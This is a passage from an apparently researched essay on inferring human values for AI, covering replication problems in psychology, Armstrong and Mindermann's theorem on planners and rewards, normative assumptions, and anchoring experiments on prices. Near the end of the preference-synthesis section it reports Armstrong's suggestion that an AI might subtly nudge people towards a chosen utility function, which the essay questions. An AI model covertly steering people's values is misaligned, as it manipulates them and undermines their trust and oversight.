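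Schimmack estimates an average effect of 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations, using what he considers the right coding. His estimates come from blog posts without peer review, and his claim about the coding needs an independent check. But an effect of that size would fit the result from the 21 laboratories, whose interval reaches 0.17, while the 0.37 implied by Chen and colleagues' recommendation would not. On present evidence, the effect, if it exists, is probably far smaller than the early literature suggested, at least in the standard experiment.

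### Shared methods and a rival explanation

The hundreds of experiments are not fully independent tests of the theory. Most used nearly the same two questions about death, so a flaw in those questions would affect all of those experiments. Many also came from the same research groups. Chih-Long Yen and Chung-Ping Cheng reanalysed the 2010 data in 2013 and found signs of bias in studies by one American team, which regularly reported larger effects than average.

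Shared methods also make it harder to tell rival theories apart. In 2006 Steven Heine, Travis Proulx and Kathleen Vohs proposed that people need the world to make sense, and that when something disrupts this, they reaffirm whatever beliefs they still have. Death is one such disruption, but the fear of death has no special role in the theory. Two years later, Proulx and Heine secretly replaced the experimenter with another person partway through a session. Participants who had not noticed the change set a higher bail for a prostitute than a control group did, as the judges had done after thinking about death.

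This is close to another case of underdetermination, although the rival theory has a smaller literature, and its experiments come from the same period and often have the same weaknesses. Even a perfect replication of the judges' experiment would support both theories. To tell them apart, researchers need experiments in which death and other disruptions should have different effects.

### Reproducibility and theories of values for AI

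Replication problems in psychology extend beyond terror management theory. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the originals had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Critics have since raised doubts about other famous studies, including the Stanford Prison Experiment.

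Gopal Sarma, Nick Hay and Adam Safron argued that this crisis bears directly on AI safety. Designers who want an AI system to learn human values have to start with assumptions about those values, and the obvious source is psychology and neuroscience. If many findings in those fields are unreliable, the designers may choose the wrong theory and build its mistakes into the system. As Turchin and Denkenberger summarise the argument, the crisis makes the correct theory hard to identify, while AI safety makes the task urgent. Sarma, Hay and Safron proposed systematically identifying the findings that matter most for understanding human values and replicating them before anyone relies on them in designing AI.

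The proposal is sensible, but replication is slow. Rife and colleagues submitted their study in July 2017, and the journal accepted the final version in February 2025. Their result concerns only one step in one theory. A replication programme would therefore have to give priority to findings that rival theories disagree about and that a design decision depends on.

Researchers also can't determine what counts as a value by replicating experiments. Sarma and Hay themselves suggested that an AI could begin with seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Turchin and Denkenberger ask why it should begin with mammals rather than apes or all vertebrates. Even if every experiment on rage replicated, a person might still regard her rage as something to overcome rather than as a value.

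### When a large literature is evidence

The number of supporting papers is informative only if we know how many studies could have counted against the claim. Suppose a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the result, and the study is large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. A significant result in the predicted direction is then 38 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, because 0.95 / 0.025 = 38. Failing to find such a result is about 20 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Either outcome would be stronger evidence than many positive papers from an unknown number of attempts.

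Several such studies together provide stronger evidence if their errors are independent. Ideally, different teams would use different methods, and some of the teams would expect the claim to be false. Schwartz's theory does better here than terror management theory, since its support includes the Estonian questionnaire and a 49-group study that also reported its poor matches. But all of these studies rely on what people say about themselves, so even a large number of them cannot rule out an error that comes from self-description.

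## Planners and rewards: why complete behavioural data do not fix values

Watching what people do avoids some of the problems of self-description, but even a complete record of behaviour doesn't settle what they value. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that knowing what a person would do in every situation is compatible with any values at all. They also argued that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. The theorem therefore supplies what Turchin and Denkenberger's survey lacked, which is rival theories of values that are equally well supported, at least where the support comes from behaviour.

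### Policies, planners and reward functions

A policy, written π, is the full rule that says what a person does in every situation, including situations that never arise. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, and serves as a formal stand-in for the person's values. A planner p is whatever turns her goals into actions, including all her biases and errors. Mathematically, a planner takes any reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function are a compatible pair if together they produce what the person actually does:

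p(R) = π.

The observer knows π and wants to find R. This is a little like having to name the first of two numbers when you know only that their product is 12. If we knew the planner, we could often work back to the reward function. Economists who infer preferences directly from choices assume that people choose what they most prefer. In most work on inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of AI research that infers reward functions from behaviour, researchers likewise assume that people act optimally or make only random errors. But people also make systematic errors, such as planning too few steps ahead or giving too much weight to the present. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat the planner as a second unknown.

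### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has two parts. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. And for every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, take the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. It returns π for R, so p(R) = π. The second part is true by definition, because a planner can produce π only if it returns π for at least one reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but it implies that knowing a person's whole policy does not rule out any reward function, since the first part holds for every R.

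Suppose a woman chooses between cake and fruit, and there are only two possible reward functions, one that favours cake and one that favours fruit. There are four possible planners: pick the favoured food, pick the other food, always pick cake, and always pick fruit. Together these make eight pairs of planner and reward function. If she takes the cake, four of the eight pairs fit her choice, and two of those four have a reward function that favours fruit. If all eight were equally probable beforehand, the probability that she favours cake is still one half.

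Now suppose the observer assigns probability 0.7 to the planner that picks the favoured food and 0.1 to each of the others. The observer then expects the woman to take the cake with probability 0.8 if she favours cake and 0.2 if she favours fruit. Seeing her take it raises the probability that she favours cake from 0.5 to 0.8. But this increase depends on the probabilities the observer assigned to the planners. Watching her take cake another thousand times would not change the result, because she would always take it under all four remaining pairs.

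Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. Here the reward function corresponds to the "ought" and behaviour to the "is".

### The cost of not knowing

Suppose an assistant has to act for the woman without knowing her reward function. Call the assistant's policy σ. Its "regret", in the technical sense, is the difference between the best total score that any policy could achieve for her and the score that σ achieves. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a lower limit on the worst case, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to unknown values:

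max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R).

Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The proof relies on reversing the reward function. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst, m. If the assistant's policy earns v under R, its regret is M − v. Under the opposite function, −R, the best possible total is −m and the policy earns −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the greatest possible regret, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

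For example, suppose the assistant orders ten desserts for the woman. Either each cake is worth 1 to her and each fruit salad −1, or the other way round. If it orders ten cakes, its regret is 0 in the first case and 20 in the second. If it alternates between cake and fruit salad, its regret is 10 in both cases, and no other policy has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two states, where alternating also gives the best guarantee but loses half of the attainable value.

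The limit concerns the worst case and doesn't show how likely that case is. Nobody would alternate between feeding a friend cake and fruit in case she secretly hates whatever she asks for. We dismiss that possibility, but her behaviour alone can't justify doing so.

### A woman who always takes the cake

Suppose the woman takes the cake whenever she can, whatever the alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy, including hers. One uses a greedy planner, which always picks the action with the highest immediate score, and another uses the opposite planner, which always picks the action with the lowest.

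| Pair | Score for cake | Score for anything else | Her mistakes | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy planner, with a reward for whatever she does | 1 | 0 | None | Give her cake |
| Anti-greedy planner, with the opposite reward | −1 | 0 | Every choice | Keep cake away from her |
| Fixed habit, with no reward at all | 0 | 0 | None | Nothing helps or harms her |

All three pairs predict every choice she will ever make. Charging her five dollars for the cake could not rule out any of them, because each pair is constructed from her policy, which already includes what she would do at that price. If she pays, the first pair gives paying a score of 1, the second treats it as another mistake, and the third makes it part of the habit.

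The greedy pair looks reasonable for this woman, because most people would agree that she likes cake. It looks much less reasonable for the dieter who ate cake on one evening. It gives her a score of 1 for breaking the diet that evening and also for keeping it on all the other evenings, so nothing she does can count as a lapse. Most people would want an account between these extremes, in which she has real aims and sometimes fails to act on them.

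### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. A standard formal version measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Each extra bit of length halves the explanation's starting probability. If the sensible account of the woman were much simpler than the degenerate ones, this rule would favour it.

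Armstrong and Mindermann's argument against this has two steps. First, no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy π, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. Second, the degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because once π is given, a few lines of code can express "always do π" or "score 1 for doing π and 0 for anything else".

Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy has 1,000,000 bits, and applying a planner to a reward function takes 100 bits. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,900 bits, since otherwise the pair plus those 100 bits would be a shorter program for the policy. If converting the policy into a degenerate pair takes 200 bits, that pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits, so it is within 300 bits of the simplest compatible pair.

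Simplicity also only weakly favours a reward function over its opposite. For any planner p, we can define a planner −p that reverses the sign of every reward function, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. So for any sensible account of what the woman wants, there is another that fits her behaviour equally well, in which she wants exactly the reverse and fails at everything she tries. Writing it down takes little more than two extra minus signs. If they add five bits, the reversed account starts out 32 times less probable than the sensible one. With only these two candidates, it still has about a 3% chance, which is high for an account that implies that everyone who is kind to her is hurting her.

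These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single digit 0 and every other pair is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, defined as those in which the conversions between pairs are short. This definition builds in much of the conclusion, but ordinary programming languages seem to meet it. For instance, finding the action with the highest score takes only a simple loop. How to define a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

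Other measures of simplicity don't remove the difficulty. Counting running time as well as length would penalise the greedy planner, which has to check the policy once for every available action, but not the fixed habit with no reward, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a way to make the other two pairs nearly as fast, by letting the planner read the reward function's code and run the policy directly. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it wouldn't exclude a pair that uses the habit in half of all situations and the greedy planner in the other half.

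### What remains unproved

So far the argument shows only that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. Occam's razor misleads an observer only if the reasonable pair is also more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and defend this informally. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgments about rationality, and nobody has turned those judgments into a formal definition.

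They offer three reasons for the conjecture. First, a sensible pair needs a great deal of information to record how strong each bias is in each situation. Second, a sensible pair depends on judgments that vary between people. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating values from errors without finding one.

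Some critics reply that this shows only that the sensible pair is complex. The policy is complex too, and the shortest program for it might contain the woman's real goals and the real processes by which she pursues them. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because the shortest way to write out her policy would be to write out the sensible pair first. The critics add that the argument, if sound, would also count against physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and they too could construct degenerate pairs, such as an empty universe with a law that lists everything that will happen.

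Armstrong answered that physicists mainly want to predict what will happen, which corresponds to finding the policy. Unlimited data and computing power would let them do that, but someone looking for values would still have to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function. As for complexity, a sensible pair determines both what the woman does and how far each action falls short of her own aims. The pair must therefore be longer than the policy unless some short method can compute the shortfalls from the policy, and nobody has found one.

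The critics seem right that this leaves the conjecture open, since an undiscovered method might still exist. In the numerical example, the answer depends on whether the sensible pair needs 999,950 bits or 1,050,000. But even if it is the simplest pair, the reversed pair is only slightly longer. Physics also has an advantage here, because physicists lose little by choosing for convenience between two divisions into laws and initial conditions that predict the same result for every possible experiment. Two divisions of the woman's policy, however, can predict all the same behaviour and still imply different answers about whether to give her cake.

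### How the brain computes

A natural objection is that values depend on how a person arrives at her actions as well as on the actions themselves, and an example from Armstrong and Mindermann supports this. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his manner that he has the better hand. The two goals are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

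Suppose we can read the program that Alice follows. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In another, she estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The first program clearly belongs to someone who wants the money, and the second to someone who wants to lose. This information is about the process behind the behaviour, so the theorem does not apply to it.

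However, the example is easy because the parts of the program have names like "chance of winning". A brain has no such labels, so someone has to work out what each of its processes represents and then decide which ones count as goals. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not, unless there was also a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the model. Armstrong promised a post on that question.

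An earlier post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes a simple machine whose goal we can't identify even though we know its whole mechanism. The machine presses the first of two buttons until an outsider presses a third button, then switches to the second. Perhaps it wants to press the first button, and the outsider's action is like forced brain surgery. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second, and the outsider has freed it from an obligation. Or perhaps the outsider changes which button gives it pleasure.

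Brain data could still help by showing that the woman deliberates about cake instead of acting from habit, which would count strongly against the third degenerate pair. But such data don't settle which of several brain processes to call values, a choice that Muehlhauser and Sotala each had to make.

### Pens, thermostats and files

One commenter on the button machine asked what a retractable pen values. The pen leaves marks until someone presses its button, and then it stops. The commenter thought the obvious answer was "none", because talk of values doesn't apply to a pen or to the machine. Another commenter thought even a thermostat was closer to having goals. Armstrong replied that many human values behave like the machine's, because considerations that may have nothing to do with value can sway them.

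This reply explains why a person can be hard to describe, but the critics are right that some descriptions in terms of goals fit far more naturally than others. For example, we can usually tell without a theorem that a thermostat set to 20 degrees is not trying to freeze the house and failing.

Another critic compared values to the files on a computer disk. A physicist could simulate every particle of a computer without mentioning files. The critic argued that Armstrong's proof, with a few words changed, would lead to the absurd conclusion that computers have no files. On this view, values are part of a useful approximate description, and we can find them with a rough assumption, such as that people's actions serve their values better than most alternatives would.

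The suggested assumption is plausible and excludes two of the degenerate pairs. If the woman hated cake, taking it would be worse than the alternatives, and if she valued nothing, it would be no better. But the assumption doesn't exclude the greedy pair, in which she values exactly what she does, so it doesn't settle whether the dieter's evening of cake was a mistake. The comparison with files also works best where people agree on how to read the disk. Engineers designed file systems and wrote down the rules, but nobody has done this for the brain.

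Armstrong generally replies to such objections that the disagreement is mostly one of emphasis. His critics say we can infer values because some assumption is obviously true, while he says we can infer them if we choose to make that assumption. He also accepts that people are good at judging what others want. He thinks this is because humans have similar mechanisms for understanding one another, so one person's guess about what a friend wants usually agrees with the friend's own account and often predicts what the friend will do next.

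He expects these shared mechanisms to fail in unfamiliar circumstances, for instance with people who have radically altered their own minds. They can also hide researchers' assumptions. His example is a programmer who trains a system to recognise clickbait, meaning headlines that people click on but don't really want to read. The programmer collects examples and adjusts the system until the results look right. At each step the programmer is judging what readers really want, even though the work may feel like ordinary debugging.

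### Learning the biases

If the planner is unknown, researchers might try to learn it from the data along with the reward function. The usual starting point is "noisy rationality", on which people choose better options more often but not always. With two options, the probability of taking the cake is

1 / (1 + e^(−bd)),

where d is how much more the person values cake than fruit, and b is how reliably she acts on her values. Suppose she takes the cake 73% of the time. Then bd is about 1. She might have a preference of 1 and a reliability of 1, or a preference of 0.5 and a reliability of 2. If we allow negative reliability, meaning that she tends to choose what she likes less, she might also have a preference of −1. More choices would fix the product bd more precisely but would not separate its two factors.

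Noisy rationality sensibly assumes that reliability is not negative, but it treats every departure from a person's values as random. If a man eats cake every evening because he is tired, the model will infer that he values cake more than his diet. Owain Evans and colleagues showed that such systematic errors can lead to wrong inferences. In 2015 they proposed a method that infers people's preferences together with specific biases, such as a tendency to discount the future too steeply. The method works for biases the researcher has thought of in advance.

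A later, more flexible proposal starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who errs systematically. Another version first learns the planner from tasks in which the researcher already knows the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call this work promising, and it fits their conclusion because both versions need modest assumptions that the behaviour being explained does not establish. The first assumes that people are nearly rational, and the second assumes that in the practice tasks they wanted what the researcher thought they wanted.

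Results on what observers can identify have become more precise since 2018. Most of them begin by assuming a planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out what remains uncertain even when we know that a person is noisily rational, how much she discounts the future and what her actions lead to. For any function Φ that gives each situation a number, we can replace the reward r(s, a) for action a in situation s with

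r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (expected Φ of the next situation),

where β is the discount factor, and her behaviour will not change. No amount of data from the same environment can distinguish the two reward functions.

For instance, suppose a man walks to a bakery, stays for one step and leaves, and β is 0.9. If we subtract 9 from his score for walking there and add 10 to his score for the step he spends inside, the changes cancel, because 10 × 0.9 = 9, and he will make the same choices. But someone using the new scores might think he hated the walk and loved the bakery, and offer him a lift they might not have offered using the original scores.

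Observing people in several environments can reduce this kind of uncertainty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a 2022 proof that an inferred reward function can carry over to new environments without being fully identified, provided the effects of actions in the observed environments differ enough to be linearly independent. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) covers situations with more than one player. It also relies on some players acting at least approximately optimally, and even then it can be impossible to recover the reward exactly from a single fixed pair of policies.

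These results are useful to anyone willing to assume a planner. They don't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns people whose rationality is unknown. Watching such people in more environments doesn't help, because their policy already covers every environment.

### Trusting regret

Armstrong's solution is to add what he calls normative assumptions, which favour one compatible pair over another even though both produce the same policy. Observations of behaviour can't support such an assumption, because they can't separate the two pairs. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong concludes that these assumptions are part of the definition of a person's reward function, not a way of discovering one that exists independently. We can only judge for ourselves whether the definition is good.

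His main example is regret, in the everyday sense. Suppose a man receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance. He says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. He may prefer the sword, or he may prefer the phone and enjoy saying the opposite. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, we can conclude that he prefers the sword.

The assumption doesn't show that the man is rational. He might want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at getting what he wants that he tells the truth by accident. So Armstrong lets him act to improve his chances of getting the sword. If he tries to get it and is then pleased to have it, the natural conclusion is that he is rational. A planner that is competent at getting swords and incompetent at lying would also fit, but it is more complex. Such explanations have to become even more complex to fit repeated experiments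 with variations. Simplicity therefore becomes useful once a normative assumption has excluded some of the alternatives.

But regret is not always sincere. A man who has just opened a present from a beloved but formal relative will probably say he likes it, even if he doesn't. We could limit the assumption to sincere regret, but we would then have to specify when regret is sincere, and a complicated specification would lose much of the benefit of a simple assumption. Armstrong suggests asking people when their own or others' regret is likely to be genuine, or looking for its signs in the brain and body. He also warns that regret can't be the only standard, since an AI might then try to minimise regret and neglect everything else. In a second post, *Normative assumptions*, he extends the idea from regret to what people say in general, which raises the same problem because people sometimes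 lie or mislead.

These assumptions supply the starting probabilities when two theories predict the same behaviour. They also make disagreement easier to locate. If one theorist trusts the dieter's regret about the cake and another trusts her enjoyment of it, they can agree about all her behaviour and still see exactly where they differ.

### A utility function from partial preferences

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for constructing a person's "utility function", which gives each whole outcome a single score based on all the person's preferences. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an AI would do most of the work of inferring preferences, while people would supply the right assumptions, definitions and methods for combining those preferences.

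The starting point is a "partial preference", a comparison that a person makes in her own mental model between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as preferences is itself a normative assumption. The theorem doesn't rule out finding the comparisons, because they are features of a person's thinking and not only of her behaviour.

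Nobody has every relevant comparison in mind at once, so the agenda adds the answers a person would give to brief hypothetical questions. The questions must be brief because a long discussion could create preferences that weren't already there. The AI then groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, gives each a weight and adds them up. People's preferences about their own preferences can raise or lower these weights.

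Suppose the dieter's craving for cake has a weight of 3 and her wish to keep the diet has a weight of 2. Cake wins by 1. If her wish not to have the craving halves the craving's weight, the diet wins by 0.5. If it reduces that weight by only a fifth, cake still wins by 0.4. The result depends on how strongly a preference about preferences should count, so a designer has to make some choices about this. Armstrong uses the person's own views about such trade-offs where he can, but he needs a procedure to start from. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he applied his procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences and came to think there might be a cleaner way to combine them.

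Armstrong accepts this looseness because he is aiming for an adequate utility function rather than a uniquely correct one. He regards the function as something to construct, and he hopes that different reasonable choices will all avoid disaster. The function also need not be morally good. It will reflect a person's selfishness or bigotry unless those attitudes rest on factual errors or conflict with stronger preferences. Armstrong gave the approach at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and thought it 95% likely that some of its ideas would help other approaches.

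One commenter doubted that a machine could extend even a simple preference, such as valuing happy experiences, to all possible situations, because it would have to know which physical systems have experiences. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this, but he thought the difficulty was in working out what a person's concepts refer to.

Another problem is that people may reject the result. Armstrong expects that if an AI told us what we really prefer, most of us would say "no", partly because we dislike having values imposed on us. He suggested involving people in the construction, and said we might even want the AI to nudge them subtly towards a utility function we were confident was safe. A commenter objected that people who discovered this would trust the AI less. Such nudging is also troubling for a theory of values, because a person's objection to an account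 of her values is some of the best evidence that the account is wrong.

### Armstrong and Turchin

Turchin told Armstrong that he was impressed by the agenda but not convinced. He objected that it assumes one model of the mind, in which conscious and unconscious mental models contain partial preferences. He said a different model, such as Freud's division into id, ego and superego, would give different values. Turchin did not claim that Freud's model was better. He wanted the model of the mind to be an explicit choice, backed by psychological research. He also made the survey's point about internal consistency, and suggested that some kind of test was needed, perhaps a game that people could play to see what might go wrong.

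Armstrong agreed that the two models could lead to different outcomes, but asked, "would either one be dramatically wrong?" He said the process had many free variables and was meant to produce an "ok" result.

This is a good answer if the aim is to avoid disaster. Two theories may disagree about whether the dieter values cake, and an assistant that follows either may still treat her well. We often accept this kind of disagreement, as when two good friends of the same person would choose different presents for her. But the answer gives up the claim that either theory is correct, and it works only if the theories agree about what matters most. Two consistent and well-supported theories might not agree about that when a powerful system applies them to situations nobody has faced before. Judging that neither is dramatically wrong also requires a standard, and the obvious one is our own preferences,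 which the utility function was supposed to capture. Armstrong recognised this difficulty and proposed keeping a few general criteria outside the construction and checking the result against them.

Turchin also questioned whether the partial preferences exist before anyone asks about them. Until someone offers him tea or coffee, he said, he has no preference between them and no mental model of the choice. When someone does, he imagines perhaps a large coffee and a small tea, and what he imagines depends on how they phrased the question. Armstrong answered that Turchin's tastes, his general liking for pleasure and his views about how to make such choices might determine which he prefers.

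## Anchored prices: orderly choices from an arbitrary start

Turchin said that he may have no preference between tea and coffee until someone offers him the choice. Economists have usually assumed that people have preferences before they choose and that their choices reveal them. They look for consistency as evidence, because if everything a woman buys fits a single ranking, it is natural to suppose that she had the ranking all along.

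### What consistent purchases show

If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost the same or less, she reveals a preference for the basket she bought. The preference is strict if the other basket would have cost less. Economists call the consistency condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A shopper violates it if she reveals a preference for basket 1 over basket 2, for basket 2 over basket 3 and so on, and then a strict preference for the last basket over basket 1.

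Two weeks of shopping are enough for a violation. Suppose a woman has $10 a week to spend on cake and fruit.

| Week | Price of a cake | Price of a piece of fruit | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 cakes, 2 pieces of fruit | $10 | $8 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 2 cakes, 4 pieces of fruit | $10 | $8 |

Each week she could have bought the other basket and had $2 left for more food. If she prefers more to less, no ranking of baskets can explain both purchases.

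Now suppose she buys 2 cakes and 6 pieces of fruit in week 1, and 6 cakes and 2 pieces of fruit in week 2. She still spends $10 each week, but at that week's prices the other basket would have cost $14. Neither purchase reveals a preference between the two baskets, so her choices are consistent.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases contains no circle of this kind, there is a utility function that gives larger baskets higher scores and never scores an affordable alternative above the basket she bought. If the record does contain one, no such function exists (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, 2024). Without the requirement that larger baskets score higher, a function that gives every basket the same score would fit any record.

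The proof also shows how to build the function. For each week t, find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of weeks s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s − cost of basket t), at week t's prices.

For the consistent shopper, we can set λ to 1 in both weeks and choose any u₁ and u₂ that differ by no more than 4. A basket of c cakes and f pieces of fruit then scores the smaller of

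u₁ + (2c + f − 10) and u₂ + (c + 2f − 10).

If u₁ and u₂ are both 0, her two baskets score the same. If u₁ is 3 and u₂ is 0, the first basket scores 3 and the second 0. Swapping the two numbers reverses the ranking. All three functions fit her purchases perfectly, but they rank the baskets differently. Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* notes that finite choice data may not determine a preference ordering in such cases, even when the choices are consistent.

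She may not have a ranking. Perhaps she just spends $6 on whichever food is cheaper that week and $4 on the other, which would produce the same purchases. Afriat's theorem guarantees that some utility function fits her purchases, but it doesn't show whether anything in her mind corresponds to that function.

Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that even people who choose at random look orderly in some respects. Suppose each shopper in a crowd divides $10 between cake and fruit at random. On average, each buys 5 cakes if cakes cost $1 and 2.5 if they cost $2. Demand falls as the price rises, as economists expect, though no shopper is trying to get anything in particular.

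Shoppers who choose at random often pass the consistency test too. With the two budgets in the table, a shopper fails only if she spends more than two-thirds of her money on the more expensive food in both weeks. If she chooses at random, this happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3, so she passes 89% of the time. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed calculating how often random choices would fail a test before treating a pass as evidence. Ten separate pairs of weeks like these would be a better test, since at most about 31% of random shoppers would pass all ten.

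A demanding test can therefore rule out that someone is choosing at random, but not that she made up her first answer and then stuck to it.

### An identity number and a keyboard

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested that possibility by showing 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay.

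The students could end up buying something. A random device decided whether the yes-or-no answer or the stated maximum would count. If the maximum counted, the researchers followed a standard procedure. They drew a price at random, and the student bought at that price if it was no higher than the maximum. Overstating the maximum risks paying too much, and understating it risks missing a good deal, so the best strategy is to be truthful.

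| Product | Average maximum, lowest fifth of identity numbers | Average maximum, highest fifth | Correlation with the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 0.42 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 0.52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 0.33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 0.33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 0.32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 0.42 |

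Each fifth contained only about eleven students, so the individual averages are rough, but the correlation was statistically significant for every product. The number accounted for between 10% and 27% of the variation in what students would pay, based on the squared correlations. Much of the rest may well have come from their tastes and budgets.

The students' relative valuations were far more stable. More than 95% of them would pay more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of arbitrary prices and orderly relative valuations "coherent arbitrariness".

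Ariely and colleagues explain it by supposing that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. If her number ends in 25, she is asked whether she would buy at $25. That price falls within both ranges, so they don't determine her answer, but she has to give one. Suppose she says yes to the ordinary wine. To be consistent, she must then value the rare wine at more than $25 as well. Her later answers will fit the first one, so someone who sees only the full set will find it consistent. They point out that a person who remembered all her past choices and accepted that preferences should form a single ranking would never make choices that violated that ranking.

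### Paying people to hear a noise

The students may have partly remembered shop prices for wine or keyboards, so the other experiments used experiences that nobody buys. In the second, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) heard a piercing 30-second tone through headphones. Ariely and colleagues asked one group whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, asked another whether they would do so for 50 cents, and asked a third group neither question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear tones of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. If a randomly drawn price was higher than their minimum, they heard the tone and received that price.

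People who had considered 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for 39.8. The third group asked for 43.9. Yet all three groups wanted more money for longer tones. Across the groups, the average was 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 seconds and 66 for a minute. The ratios between the prices for the three durations were about the same in every group. The groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds of hearing the tone and naming prices. Anyone who looked at only one group would have seen a sensible relation between price and duration, and might have concluded that its members knew what a minute of noise was worth to them.

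The third experiment used tones ten times as long, payments ten times as large and the first three digits of the identity number. Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average and the others for $5.76. The order of the tones had a striking effect:

| Length of tone | Average price when lengths increased | Average price when lengths decreased |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 (first) | $2.01 (last) |
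| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 (last) | $5.16 (first) |

People who started with the short tone had to go up from their first price, while those who started with the long one had to come down. Both groups were consistent, but by the end they valued the same tones very differently.

Two further experiments tested whether the first number would lose its influence. In one, people in small groups bid against each other, and the three lowest bidders heard the tone and received the fourth-lowest bid as payment. The average payment was 8 cents in groups that had first considered 10 cents, and 59 cents in groups that had first considered a dollar. Bids within a group moved closer together over time, but the two sets of groups did not converge. In the other experiment, people considered 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different noises, in rising or falling order. On the third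 noise, the falling group still asked for more (63 cents against 45), although it had just considered 10 cents and the rising group had just considered 90.

A sixth experiment used no money. People had to choose between hearing the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink. On average, those whose first question mentioned one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, and those whose first question mentioned three minutes would put up with 162 seconds.

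Ariely and colleagues conclude that demand curves "need not reveal true consumer preferences". But some of their results suggest a narrower effect. After the third experiment, the students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, and the identity number made no difference to the ranking. The first number also had no detectable effect when people chose between the noise and having a finger squeezed in a vice. The students seem to have known reasonably well how unpleasant the noise was but had little idea how to express that in dollars. The drink experiment shows that the problem extends beyond money, but it also asked people to convert one quantity into another.

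### How well the finding has held up

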